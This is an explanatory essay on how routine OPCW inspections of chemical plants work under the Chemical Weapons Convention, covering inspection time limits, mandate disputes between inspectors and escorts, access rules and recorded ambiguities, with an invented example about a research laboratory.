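# Time limits, mandate limits and recorded uncertainties in chemical weapons industry inspections, and what they suggest for visits to AI facilities

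## How a routine inspection of a chemical plant works

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an arms control treaty that has been in force since April 1997 and binds 193 states. It bans them from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they hold and to destroy or convert the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, work under a Director-General and include full-time inspectors with technical training.

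For the first two decades, those inspectors spent most of their time watching states destroy weapons. By the end of 2017, weapons-related work had taken about 260,000 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day) and industry inspections about 56,000, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018). The United States, the last state with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023, and 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024 were at industrial sites (OPCW, 2025).

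The treaty covers commercial industry because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) restates the rule that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The same chemical can be lawful in a factory. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink and is also one step away from mustard gas. Because inspectors cannot see a chemical's purpose, they check whether a plant makes what its government says it makes, in roughly the amounts declared, and whether the product goes where the records show it going.

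### Who owes what to whom

Governments, rather than companies, are answerable to the OPCW. The country where the plant is located (the "inspected State Party") must send the OPCW yearly declarations of its relevant chemical activities and let inspectors in to check them. It places matching duties on its companies through national law, which in Britain means the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for firms that may be inspected, explains that a company risks prosecution in Britain if it fails to keep adequate records or give inspectors enough access. Other member states may also take such a failure as a sign that Britain is breaking the treaty.

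Each state handles this through a government office called its National Authority. The British one is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. It collects the companies' data, receives the notice of an inspection and supplies the escorts. These officials stay with the inspectors throughout and speak for the state. A British escort team usually consists of two ministry officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

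The escorts' stated objectives are to get the inspectors everything they legitimately need, quickly, but also to minimize disruption, protect the company's confidential information and keep the team within the limits of the Convention. They can object to a request if they think it goes beyond the inspectors' written instructions. The inspectors may seek only information that is necessary and relevant to the inspection. They follow the plant's safety rules and let its staff operate the equipment.

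### Four kinds of site

Whether inspectors may visit a chemical works depends on what it makes and how much. The treaty lists chemicals in three Schedules and has a further category for plants that make none of them. It defines a plant as one production unit with its supporting parts, and a plant site as the whole works, which may hold several plants.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no lawful use, including nerve and blister agents, and every declared facility that produces them is open to inspection. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors (the ingredients of toxic chemicals) that have limited commercial use. A Schedule 2 plant site can be inspected if a plant there produces, processes or consumes more than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes in a year, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk but that also have a history in weapons,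 and its threshold is 200 tonnes of production a year.

By far the largest group is "other chemical production facilities", or OCPFs, which are plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are on none of the three lists. Inspectors visit them because of their equipment rather than their products, since the equipment is versatile enough that someone could use it to make toxic chemicals.

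2024 is the most recent year for which the OPCW has published both the number of inspectable sites and the number inspected. The Director-General's March 2026 statement covers the 2025 inspections.

| Kind of site | Inspectable, 2017 | Inspected, 2017 | Inspectable, end of 2024 | Inspected, 2024 | Inspected, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 27 | 11 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 189 | 42 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
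| Schedule 3 | 401 | 19 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,234 | 169 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 4,851 | 241 | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

At the 2024 pace, inspectors would reach the average Schedule 2 plant site every five or six years and the average OCPF once in 32 years. These averages are crude because the OPCW's selection algorithms consider the risk a site seems to pose and when inspectors last went there. British Schedule 2 sites, for example, have had a visit every three to four years. Still, inspectors visit most OCPFs very rarely and cannot count on returning soon to settle what the first visit left open. OCPF inspections are also smaller, taking about 8 inspector-days on average in 2024, compared with 18 for Schedule 2.

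The yearly total of industry inspections was 241 from 2015 to 2019, fell to 82 in 2020 because of the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, security conditions and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from meeting the 2026 plan. In November, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, quoted a new Director-General as saying that states had left about a quarter of the year's budget unpaid and that all divisions had orders to pause operational activities from 1 December.

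### The mandate

Every inspection has its own mandate, the Director-General's written instructions to the team. The inspectors hand it over when they land, and the escorts check it for accuracy and for the Director-General's signature. According to the UK government's guide, it contains:

- the name of the inspected State Party, and the name and location of the plant site;
- the point of entry, which is the airport where the team arrives;
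- the names of the team leader and the other inspectors;
- the type of inspection and its aims;
- any special or operational instructions;
- a reference to the list of approved equipment that the team may use.

The team usually has three aims, though they vary somewhat with the kind of site. It has to verify that the declaration is consistent with what it finds, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals (and above all does not produce them), and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes.

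These aims take inspectors to different parts of a site. They check a declaration mostly by examining paperwork. Undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals could be anywhere on the site, so looking for them gives the team a reason to ask for access well away from the declared plant. Inspectors typically want to see laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused plants, the fire station and the first-aid room. The British guide tells companies to expect interest in detectors, fume cupboard filters and the medicines that first-aiders keep, presumably because anyone making a nerve agent would need unusual protection against it.

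The test for diversion is a mass balance, which is bookkeeping in tonnes. What a site had at the start, plus what it made and bought, should equal what it used, sold, lost and sent away as waste, plus what is left:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

In an invented example, a plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, made 40, turned 30 into other products, sold 12 and lost 1 as waste. Two tonnes should remain. If the tank holds half a tonne, the company has to explain the missing 1.5 tonnes. An OCPF normally has no declared scheduled chemical to trace, and inspectors use the records there to verify the total amount of declared chemicals that the site made in the previous calendar year.

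### From notice to departure

An inspection starts with a notice from The Hague to the National Authority, which telephones the company at once. For a Schedule 1 facility, the notice comes at least 24 hours before the team reaches the country. For other sites, it comes before the team reaches the site, at least 48 hours ahead for Schedule 2 and at least 120 hours ahead for Schedule 3 and OCPF sites. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the same periods.

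The team usually has two to four inspectors. The escorts meet the team at the airport and check its passports and equipment against the mandate and the approved lists. They must get the team to the plant site within 12 hours of its arrival.

The company gives a briefing there, which may last up to three hours, though one is usually enough. It covers the site's history and layout, the declared plants, the basis of the declaration, safety rules and any concerns about confidentiality. The briefing is important because states do not declare manufacturing processes to the OPCW, so the inspectors arrive knowing little about how the site operates.

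The team may then tour the site. It presents an inspection plan, on paper or aloud, that sets out which areas it wants to see, in what order and roughly when. The escorts and the company discuss the plan and agree to it. The parties can change it later, but the British guide says they very rarely do.

In the physical inspection that follows, inspectors walk through the areas in the plan, question the managers who run them, and may watch staff take inventory. Occasionally they ask for chemical samples, which plant staff take while the inspectors and escorts watch. This happened in 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

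The team then compares production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts with the declaration, going back three calendar years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites and one year at the others. The inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or OCPF site, unless the parties agree to an extension.

The team writes its preliminary findings within a further 24 hours. The escorts and the company see a draft and can propose corrections or point out sensitive business information, and then both sides sign. The team records anything still unresolved in the findings under one of a few set labels. Before the team leaves, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the plant's consent. The final report usually follows from The Hague within about two weeks, and the host can comment on it.

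### Managed access

Chemical companies have many secrets unrelated to weapons, such as recipes, customers and reactor designs. The Convention lets them protect these through managed access, which limits what inspectors see but still lets them do their task. A company can clear unrelated papers from an office, cover a piece of equipment, log off computers or restrict how many inspectors enter a sensitive area.

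A subtler method is random selective access. The inspectors choose one item out of many, such as a building or filing cabinet, and the company may black out unrelated secrets in the documents they pick. If the company cannot predict the choice, a clean result for one cabinet is some evidence that the rest are clean too.

Anyone who uses managed access must still show compliance. If a company hides a vessel under a sheet, it has to satisfy the inspectors in some other way that the vessel is not used for anything prohibited. The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because a plant that routinely hides things will attract suspicion and more questions.

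### Challenge inspections

A routine inspection does not imply that anyone suspects the host. Most declared sites are eligible, selection is partly random, and the visits are meant to build confidence and deter violations. A member state that suspects another can use a separate treaty procedure, the challenge inspection, which it can request at any site in the other state, declared or not. A challenge inspection comes with only 12 hours' notice and may last up to 84 hours. Its team is larger and works around the clock, whereas routine inspectors try to keep to the plant's normal working hours.

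No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The British guide says that none has initiated or received one, although Britain and some others have held practice exercises with the OPCW. The OPCW's reports for 2017 and 2024 each record that no state requested a challenge inspection that year. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The Director-General's March statement describes no request, and neither does TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), a short news item on the member states' annual meeting that November.

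*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes on Syria. More recently, allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war have led to a dialogue between the parties under Article IX of the treaty, which also contains the challenge procedure. As of March 2026, the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and the Director-General told member states that the Secretariat had no authority to act there on its own initiative.

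## Ninety-six hours at some plants, twenty-four at others

The inspection rules are in the Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Part II of the annex contains the general rules, and Parts VII, VIII and IX cover Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs respectively. Each of those three parts sets its time limit in a single sentence. For Schedule 2 sites, the "period of inspection shall not last more than 96 hours" (Part VII, paragraph 29). The wording for Schedule 3 sites (Part VIII, paragraph 24) and OCPFs (Part IX, paragraph 20) is the same, except that the limit is 24 hours. All three sentences add that "extensions may be agreed between the inspection team and the inspected State Party".

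Inspections of Schedule 1 facilities have no fixed time limit. How often inspectors visit and how long they stay depend on the risk the facility poses to the treaty's purpose, given the quantities of chemicals it makes, its characteristics and the work done there.

### When the clock runs

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the inspection rules that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, defines the "period of inspection" as the time from the team's arrival at the site until its departure, "exclusive of time spent on briefings before and after the verification activities".

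The time limit therefore excludes the airport checks, the journey to the plant and the company's opening briefing of up to three hours. It also excludes the meeting after the inspection where the team goes through its preliminary findings with the escorts and the site's staff. That meeting has to finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, and the UK government tells companies that those hours are in addition to the 24 or 96.

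Without an extension, the longest possible stay at a Schedule 2 plant site is 3 + 96 + 24 = 123 hours. At a Schedule 3 or OCPF site it is 3 + 24 + 24 = 51 hours, more than half of which is for briefing and reporting.

It is less clear whether the site tour counts toward the time limit. The British guide places the tour before the inspection begins, but the treaty's definition exempts only briefings, and a tour may not qualify as one. If it counts, a two-hour tour of a large site uses a twelfth of a 24-hour visit. The team can skip the tour and start the physical inspection straight after the briefing.

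The definition has no exception for nights either, so the hours inspectors spend in a hotel seem to count. This fits the British guide's remark that the treaty allows inspectors to ask to work around the clock. In practice they do not work through the night, so much of the permitted time passes without any inspection.

### Two visits that start on the same Monday

To get a rough idea of how much working time is left, suppose two teams, each of three inspectors, arrive at 9 am on a Monday, one at a Schedule 2 plant site and the other at an OCPF. Both sites are open from 8 am to 5 pm, each briefing takes one hour, and the inspectors take a short lunch break on site.

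| | Schedule 2 plant site | OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing (outside the count) | Monday, 9–10 am | Monday, 9–10 am |
| Clock starts | Monday, 10 am | Monday, 10 am |
| Clock stops | Friday, 10 am | Tuesday, 10 am |
| Working hours within the limit | 36 | 9 |
| Latest end of the findings meeting | Saturday, 10 am | Wednesday, 10 am |
| Full calendar years of records to check | 3 | 1 |

The OCPF team has seven working hours on Monday and two on Tuesday, a total of 9. The Schedule 2 team has seven on Monday, nine on each of the next three days and two on Friday, a total of 36. The starting time makes no difference, because any 24 hours that run from one working day into the next contain one full day's worth of plant hours. With an hour off for lunch each day, the totals fall to 8 and 32. Inspectors who keep to plant hours therefore have a third of the time the treaty allows, or slightly more.

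Weekends can reduce the working time further. If the Schedule 2 team starts its clock at 10 am on a Thursday, its 96 hours end at 10 am on Monday. A chemical plant may well operate through the weekend, but the people who keep its sales and purchasing records may not be there. If the team works only on weekdays, it gets 18 working hours instead of 36.

A team can make up some of the difference by splitting up. The British guide mentions that inspectors sometimes form two groups at a large or complex site, so one might go through the warehouse while the other is in the laboratory. This works only if the host has enough escorts and knowledgeable staff for both groups. Three inspectors working in parallel would have 27 inspector-hours at the OCPF and 108 at the Schedule 2 site.

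The OCPF has the shorter inspection but gets more notice, at least five days compared with at least two for the Schedule 2 site. The extra time to find records and prepare managers lets inspectors do more in their nine hours. It would also give a company with something to hide longer to move it.

### What fills the hours

The treaty lists the areas that inspectors may visit at a Schedule 2 or 3 plant, following the chemical through production. The list starts with the area where ingredients arrive, then covers the equipment that prepares them, the feed lines with their valves and flow meters, and the outside of the reaction vessels. It also includes the lines to storage or further processing, the control equipment, the waste treatment and the area for handling batches that fail their specification. Part IX has no such list for OCPFs, which vary much more.

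Then there are the records. Schedule 2 inspectors go through three calendar years, while inspectors at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites go through one, and all of them also look at records for the current year up to the day of the visit. This narrows the gap between the two limits considerably. On the figures above, the Schedule 2 team has 36 working hours for three full years, or 12 for each, and the OCPF team has 9 hours for one. If both visits take place in the middle of the year, the figures are about 10 hours and 6 hours per year of records. The longer visit is therefore less than twice as generous in this respect, although it is four times as long. (All of this assumes that inspectors spend their time entirely on records, which they do not, but the comparison holds as long as both teams spend the same share on them.)

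The two teams also need different degrees of precision. A Schedule 2 site declares the total amount of each chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. An OCPF declares only a range for its total production: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. If an OCPF has declared the middle range and its production records point to about 4,000 tonnes, the inspectors don't need a closer estimate, since even an error of 2,000 tonnes would leave the site in the same range. A Schedule 2 team has no such margin, because one tonne of some Schedule 2 chemicals, or one kilogram of the most sensitive ones, is enough to make the whole site declarable.

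Schedule 3 sites also declare production in ranges, from "30 to 200 tonnes" up to "above 100,000 tonnes". But according to the British guide, inspectors carry out a mass balance there, as they do at Schedule 2 sites, and have only 24 hours for it.

A British company should have a lot of paperwork ready for a Schedule 2 visit. Besides three years of production, consumption, import and export records, the list includes sales invoices and credit notes, flow diagrams, operating procedures, waste records and the past year's purchases of raw materials. The company may need to break its production figures down by month, week or batch. It should also have maintenance and downtime records, which presumably help inspectors check whether a plant could have made what it declared, or more.

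The visits differ partly in how much the parties settle beforehand. A Schedule 2 site normally has a facility agreement between the government and the OPCW, which sets out detailed inspection procedures for that site. The other two kinds of site have one only if the government asks for it. Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site also have firmer access to records. Part VII obliges the host to provide it "as appropriate", whereas Parts VIII and IX make access depend on both sides agreeing that the records would help. Part II gives inspectors a general right to see documents they consider relevant, but the later parts take precedence where they differ from it. Teams at the other two kinds of site therefore have more to arrange on the spot, and any discussion about access to records uses up part of their 24 hours.

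On the first visit to a Schedule 2 site, inspectors also draft the facility agreement, unless both sides agree that they do not need one, and assess the site's risk, which affects how often inspectors return and how much they do on later visits. They base the assessment on the toxicity of the chemicals and end-products, the quantities of scheduled chemicals and their ingredients stored there, the capacity of the plants, and how easily someone could convert the site to making toxic chemicals and filling containers with them.

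Companies can speed up an inspection considerably. A clear briefing, which does not use up inspection time, can save inspectors hours of questions. The British guide also asks companies to provide lunch on site, because the work goes faster if inspectors don't have to leave.

### Extending a visit

A team that runs out of time can stay longer only if the inspected State Party's representative agrees. The three duration clauses each include this rule, and Part II, paragraph 59 of the annex repeats it for all inspections. During a visit, the representative is presumably the leader of the escorts. The company is not a party to the agreement, but the escorts would have good reason to consult it because its staff have to stay available. The clauses set no maximum for an extension, list no acceptable grounds for one, and do not require the State Party to explain a refusal.

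This gives the host some power over the outcome. It could answer questions slowly, let the hours run out and then decline to add more. Several other rules in the OPCW's text make that a risky tactic, however:

- Escorts must not delay the team or hinder it in its work.
- The host has to clear up ambiguities during the inspection, rather than afterwards.
- The final report has to describe how the host cooperated.
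- If the cooperation was poor, the Director-General has to take it up with the government.

Missing records can also lead the team to report an "uncertainty", the OPCW's most serious label for an unresolved issue. The inspectors cannot force the host to grant an extension, but they can record why they needed one. A host with nothing to hide would usually do better to grant another half-day than to have its government answer questions from the OPCW.

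It is hard to tell from the OPCW's yearly statistics how often any of this happens. The main inspection tables in its summaries for 2017 and 2018 count sites, inspections and inspector-days, but not hours on site or extensions, so they don't show how many teams asked for more time or how many hosts refused.

### Whether the limit binds

A time limit binds if inspectors would stay longer without it. The closest published measure of this is inspector-days per visit. According to the OPCW, 42 Schedule 2 inspections took 887 inspector-days in 2017, or about 21 each. The 19 Schedule 3 inspections took 160, or about 8 each, and the 169 OCPF inspections took 1,876, or about 11 each. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) contains the next year's figures. The summaries for both years also include running totals since 1997, which readers can use to calculate the earlier average.

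| Inspector-days per visit | Time limit | 1997–2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | none | 17.2 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Schedule 2 | 96 hours | 23.4 | 21.1 | 23.4 |
| Schedule 3 | 24 hours | 15.6 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| OCPF | 24 hours | 12.6 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

These averages can't be compared directly with the limits because they measure different things. Four inspectors who used every permitted hour at an OCPF, including the briefing and the time for the findings, would be there for 51 hours. Counting 24 hours as a day, that is 8.5 inspector-days, which is less than the 2017 average of 11.1. At a Schedule 2 site, the same team would reach 20.5 inspector-days, just under the 2017 average of 21.1. Since British companies can usually expect two to four inspectors, the OPCW's figures probably include something besides time on site, such as travel, or count part of a day as a whole one.

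The 2017 averages are weak evidence that teams use all the time they are allowed. If the OPCW counts whole calendar days, the OCPF visit in the example falls on three days (Monday to Wednesday), which makes 9 to 12 inspector-days for a team of three or four. The Schedule 2 visit falls on six days, which makes 18 to 24. Both averages are within those ranges, but shorter visits plus a day or two of travel would produce the same averages.

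Schedule 1 inspections are a better test because they have no time limit. If 96 hours were too short for most Schedule 2 inspections, one might expect inspectors to spend longer at Schedule 1 facilities. In 2017 and 2018 they spent slightly less time there than on Schedule 2 visits, at just under 20 inspector-days per visit. The comparison is imperfect, as there are only 11 Schedule 1 inspections a year and the facilities handle much smaller quantities than commercial plants. Still, it suggests that the length of a Schedule 2 visit depends more on the work than on the time limit.

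The fall at Schedule 3 sites supports the same conclusion. Inspector-days per visit nearly halved between the 1997–2016 average and 2017, then rose in 2018, but only to about 10. The 24-hour limit stayed the same throughout, so a change in the limit did not cause the fall. Smaller teams, quicker reporting and combined trips are all plausible causes.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that teams generally finish in time. The OPCW reports that it met the aims in the mandate at every inspection in 2017 and 2018. According to the British guide for companies, a good briefing could help inspectors finish sooner, which would make little sense if teams always stayed until the last hour.

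However, a team that finishes in time may have cut the job down to fit. Inspectors with nine working hours will presumably plan a nine-hour inspection and choose a few buildings at a site that has dozens. The time limit would then restrict what they inspect without ever causing an overrun or an unmet aim. This concern is much stronger for the 24-hour visits than for the 96-hour ones.

### Taking samples within a day

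Chemical sampling is the most demanding task a team might try to fit into 24 hours. The inspectors need about 20 square metres of laboratory space, with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard, and they may have to leave their instruments on overnight. In Britain the equipment goes straight to the plant, where the escorts check it, instead of going through airport checks with the team. Two extra inspectors usually come to do the analysis.

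In 2017, the OPCW took samples at two OCPFs, and both times the team finished the inspection, including the analysis, within the 24-hour limit. It sampled at two more OCPFs in 2018. The 2017 inspections show that a day can be enough even for a technically demanding visit.

Two cases out of 169 are too few to generalise much from. The OPCW describes both as "subsequent" inspections, which suggests that inspectors had been to these sites before, and knowing the layout would have saved them time. A team of five or six can also do far more work than a team of three. At Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors have more time, sampling was more common, with eight cases among 42 inspections in 2017 and seven in 2018. Even that is well below what the treaty text seems to envisage. Part VII says that sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites, whereas the rules for the other two kinds of site say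 only that it "may be".

### Saving time outside the limit

The OPCW has found it easier to save time on the work around an inspection than on the inspection itself. In September 2016 it introduced updated report templates for Schedule 1, 2 and 3 inspections, which streamlined the work after an inspection and so shortened the team's stay. The time saved comes from the 24 hours allowed for the findings, so inspectors get no more time to look around.

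Combining two inspections in one trip saves more. In what the OPCW calls a sequential inspection, a team goes straight from one plant site to another instead of returning to The Hague in between. The OPCW recorded 26 of these in 2007, 58 in 2017 and 57 in 2018. Of the 58 in 2017, 45 stayed within a single country and 13 covered two. The OPCW estimates that the 2017 sequential inspections saved at least €400,000 in travel costs and 130 inspector-weeks of work. At five days a week, that is 650 inspector-days, about a fifth of all the inspector-days it spent on industry that year.

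States also have to agree to this. Twelve of the 13 states that received four or more industry inspections in 2017 agreed. At the end of that year, five states with eligible sites had not accepted sequential inspections in any form: Azerbaijan, Georgia, Pakistan, Russia and Vietnam.

Each plant site still has its own time limit, so combining two inspections in one trip does not shorten the time allowed at either. It may make the first inspection harder to extend, though, because the team is due at the second site on a set date.

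### Where the limits came from

The Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiated the treaty, had settled on the 96-hour limit by the summer of 1992. The 10 August version of its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) contains the Schedule 2 clause in exactly the words of the final treaty, under the same paragraph number. Negotiators were still changing other passages that summer. For example, the version circulated on 22 June placed weapons stores under "systematic international on-site verification", which the August version shortened to "systematic verification".

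The August draft also had the other restrictions on Schedule 2 inspections, including 48 hours' notice and at most two inspections per site in a calendar year. For Schedule 1 facilities, it already let the duration depend on risk. So the negotiators had written a flexible rule for the most dangerous chemicals, but they chose a fixed time limit for a category made up mostly of ordinary businesses.

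The clause gives no reason for choosing 96 hours, but the rules around it suggest that the burden on the host was a large part of the reason. Part II requires inspectors to cause "the least possible inconvenience" and to avoid hampering or delaying a plant's operation. The final treaty also caps a country's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections each year at three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections, or 192 hours at 24 hours each. With 1,000 sites the formula would give 53, so the ceiling of 20 applies.

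Companies have good reasons to want short visits. During an inspection, a company must give the inspectors a lockable room, find separate space for the escorts, keep its plant and laboratory managers available to answer questions, and have staff accompany the visitors everywhere. Each additional day also gives outsiders more opportunity to see things unrelated to weapons that the company wants to keep private. Most of these companies have done nothing to invite suspicion. A fixed maximum lets them plan for the disruption and gives them some protection against a prolonged visit.

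The inspectors' case for more time rests mainly on their hardest aim, verifying that a site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. This is more open-ended than checking a production range against a year of records, because the chemicals could be in any building, and inspectors can search little of a large site in nine working hours. More time would also let them follow up odd answers on the spot, which matters most at OCPFs because decades may pass before another team visits.

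But longer visits would also reduce the number of sites the OPCW could inspect with the same staff time. In 2017 it spent 1,876 inspector-days inspecting 169 OCPFs, 4 per cent of those open to inspection. If each visit had taken as many inspector-days as one to a Schedule 2 site, the same total would have covered about 89, or 2 per cent. Inspections would have been more thorough but about half as frequent.

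## When escorts say a request goes beyond the mandate

Part II, paragraph 39 of the Verification Annex also requires inspectors to "strictly observe" the Director-General's instructions and to "refrain from activities going beyond" their mandate. The escorts see the mandate when the team lands, so they can compare any later request with it.

Other paragraphs of Part II give the inspectors broad rights. They have "unimpeded access to the inspection site" and choose which items to inspect (paragraph 45). They may interview any of the plant's staff, as long as representatives of the state are present (46), and examine any records they "deem relevant" to their task (47). Escorts may accompany them but must not delay or hinder them (41). Both an inspector who goes beyond the mandate and an escort who obstructs a legitimate request are therefore breaking the rules.

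The mandate's aims are often too broad to show whether the inspectors or the escorts are right. One aim at an OCPF is to verify that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. That is too general to settle whether inspectors may enter a particular locked room, so the two sides soon end up arguing about the treaty instead.

### Objecting to a question

Paragraph 46 contains a procedure for objections, but it covers only questions to the plant's staff:

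1. An inspector asks an employee a question in front of an escort.
2. The escort objects that the question is not relevant to the inspection.
3. The team leader either drops the question or explains why it is relevant.
4. If the leader insists, the team gives the question to the inspected State Party in writing, for a reply.
5. If the state still refuses, the team may note the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of the report on the host's cooperation.

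The right to object belongs to the state, so a company that dislikes a question has to persuade the escorts to object. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, a commentary written before the treaty entered into force, points out that states don't have to send escorts at all and might not send them to routine industry inspections. In that case, nobody on site could exercise the state's right to object.

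Putting the question in writing also changes who has to answer it. The U.S. government holds that individual employees are not absolutely required to answer inspectors, which preserves their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. But the government must supply any information necessary for the inspection. If for any reason it doesn't require or allow staff to answer, the inspectors will "almost certainly" note this in their report.

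This duty is somewhat circular, because the two sides disagree about whether the information is necessary. The team leader's explanation is enough to require a written question, but paragraph 46 does not bind the host to the leader's view of relevance.

The paragraph sets no deadline for the written reply either, which matters most on a short visit. The OCPF team in the earlier timetable has from 10 am on Monday to 10 am on Tuesday. If it submits a question at 3 pm on Monday and gets the answer at 9 am on Tuesday, it has one hour left to follow up.

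### Clearing up an ambiguity

Paragraph 51 deals with ambiguities, which are things inspectors see or hear but cannot explain. The inspectors must ask for clarification promptly, through the state's representative. The representative must then provide, during the inspection, whatever clarification is "necessary to remove the ambiguity".

If a question about an object or building on the inspection site remains open, either side can ask for a photograph. The inspectors may not take it themselves. Under paragraph 48, an escort or a member of the plant's staff takes it, the inspectors check that it shows what they asked for, and each side keeps a copy. The U.S. government says this reduces opportunities for photographs unrelated to the inspection. Paragraph 51 does not specify whether the photograph must show the inside of a building, and a picture of the outside might reveal little about what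 people do there.

If the ambiguity remains, the inspectors must notify the Technical Secretariat immediately. They can do this from the site, since paragraph 44 lets them contact headquarters at any time while they are in the country. They must also include the unresolved question in their report, along with the host's explanations and copies of any photographs. The host has one more chance to resolve the ambiguity at the meeting on the preliminary findings, which takes place after the inspection's time limit has passed.

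The team *may* note a refusal to answer a question, but it *must* report an ambiguity it could not resolve. A team leader who cares about an unanswered question therefore has a reason to present it as an ambiguity, if there is something specific to explain.

### Access beyond the declared plant

The later parts of the annex override the general rules wherever the two differ (paragraph 66), on records and on other matters. The general rules look fairly favourable to inspectors, but the later parts are much less so at some kinds of site. The table compares the wording of these later parts in the OPCW's text of the Convention.

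| | Schedule 2 (Part VII) | Schedule 3 (Part VIII) | OCPF (Part IX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plant | Focus of the inspection | Focus of the inspection | Focus of the inspection, but the host may manage access |
| Rest of the plant site | Access "shall be granted" | "the extent of such access shall be agreed" | "the extent of such access shall be agreed" |
| Records | Access "shall be provided, as appropriate" | Access only where both sides "agree that such access will assist" | Access only where both sides "agree that such access will assist" |
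| Sending samples to an outside laboratory | The team decides, under Part II | Needs the host's agreement | Needs the host's agreement |

At a Schedule 2 site, the host's duty to clarify ambiguities includes letting inspectors into other parts of the site. The facility agreement governs this access, and if there is no agreement, managed access rules apply. The host can therefore restrict what inspectors see, but it has to grant some access.

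At Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, inspectors can request access to the rest of the site only "for clarification of ambiguities", and they must agree with the host on the extent of that access. An OCPF host also has the right to manage access within the declared plant.

How much this weakens the general rights depends on how one reads paragraph 66. According to the U.S. government, a specific rule prevails whenever it differs from a general one, even if the two do not conflict, and any doubt is settled in favour of the specific rule. This interpretation does not bind other governments, but it follows the wording closely. Under it, inspectors at an OCPF largely lose their general rights to unimpeded access and to any records they consider relevant.

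Inspectors keep their rights to ask questions and to have ambiguities explained, because Parts VIII and IX set no different rules for either, and both refer to paragraph 51. At an OCPF, they can insist on an explanation of what is behind a door or in a filing cabinet, even if they may not be able to have it opened.

### An invented example: the research laboratory

Suppose an OCPF site makes about 4,000 tonnes of plasticisers a year in one declared plant. Its research laboratory is 300 metres from the plant. At 2 pm on Monday, an inspector notices an air-filtering unit on the laboratory's roof, much larger than any on the production buildings, and asks to go inside. The company replies that the laboratory tests new pesticides for a customer whose contract forbids visitors. The escort says the request goes beyond the mandate.

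The inspector can point out that the mandate names the whole plant site, and that the annex's definition of a plant site explicitly includes "research and development laboratories". One of the team's aims is to verify the absence of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and Part IX applies this aim to plant sites, not just to the declared plants within them. A few grams of a nerve agent are more likely to be found in a laboratory than in a plasticiser plant.

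The inspector also has a specific reason to ask about the filter. The definitions in the FAS copy of the annex mention special air-filtering equipment as an example of what could distinguish a chemical weapons factory from an ordinary one. The filter is not suspicious in itself, since pesticide research can require good ventilation too. Once the inspector asks, the escort has to clear up the ambiguity before the inspection ends.

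The escort can argue that Part IX makes the plants that produce the declared chemicals the focus of the inspection, and that the definition of a plant includes a "control analytical laboratory" but not a research laboratory. Inspectors need the host's agreement on the extent of their access to anything outside the plant, and the host has not agreed. The escort can also argue that Part IX takes precedence over the general right to unimpeded access.

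The escort can add that an inspection aim does not give inspectors a right of entry. One paragraph of Part IX sets out what inspectors should verify, and others set out how they may do it. Paragraph 51 obliges the host to provide clarification, which the host can do without opening the door. The filter's specifications and a conversation with the laboratory manager might be enough.

I think the escort is wrong about the mandate, because the laboratory is part of the site it names and the inspector is pursuing one of its aims. But the escort has a good argument about access, and would do better to concede the point about the mandate and rely on Part IX's requirement for agreement.

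Whether that requirement allows a complete refusal depends on the word "extent". The inspector can argue that the two sides only have to agree on how much access to give, which implies that there will be some. The records clause in Part IX supports this by contrast, because it makes access itself depend on agreement. The escort can reply that Part VII says access "shall be granted" and Part IX does not, so the drafters must have meant something weaker for OCPFs. Both arguments are reasonable and the text does not settle the matter, but in practice the inspector can't enter until someone lets them in.

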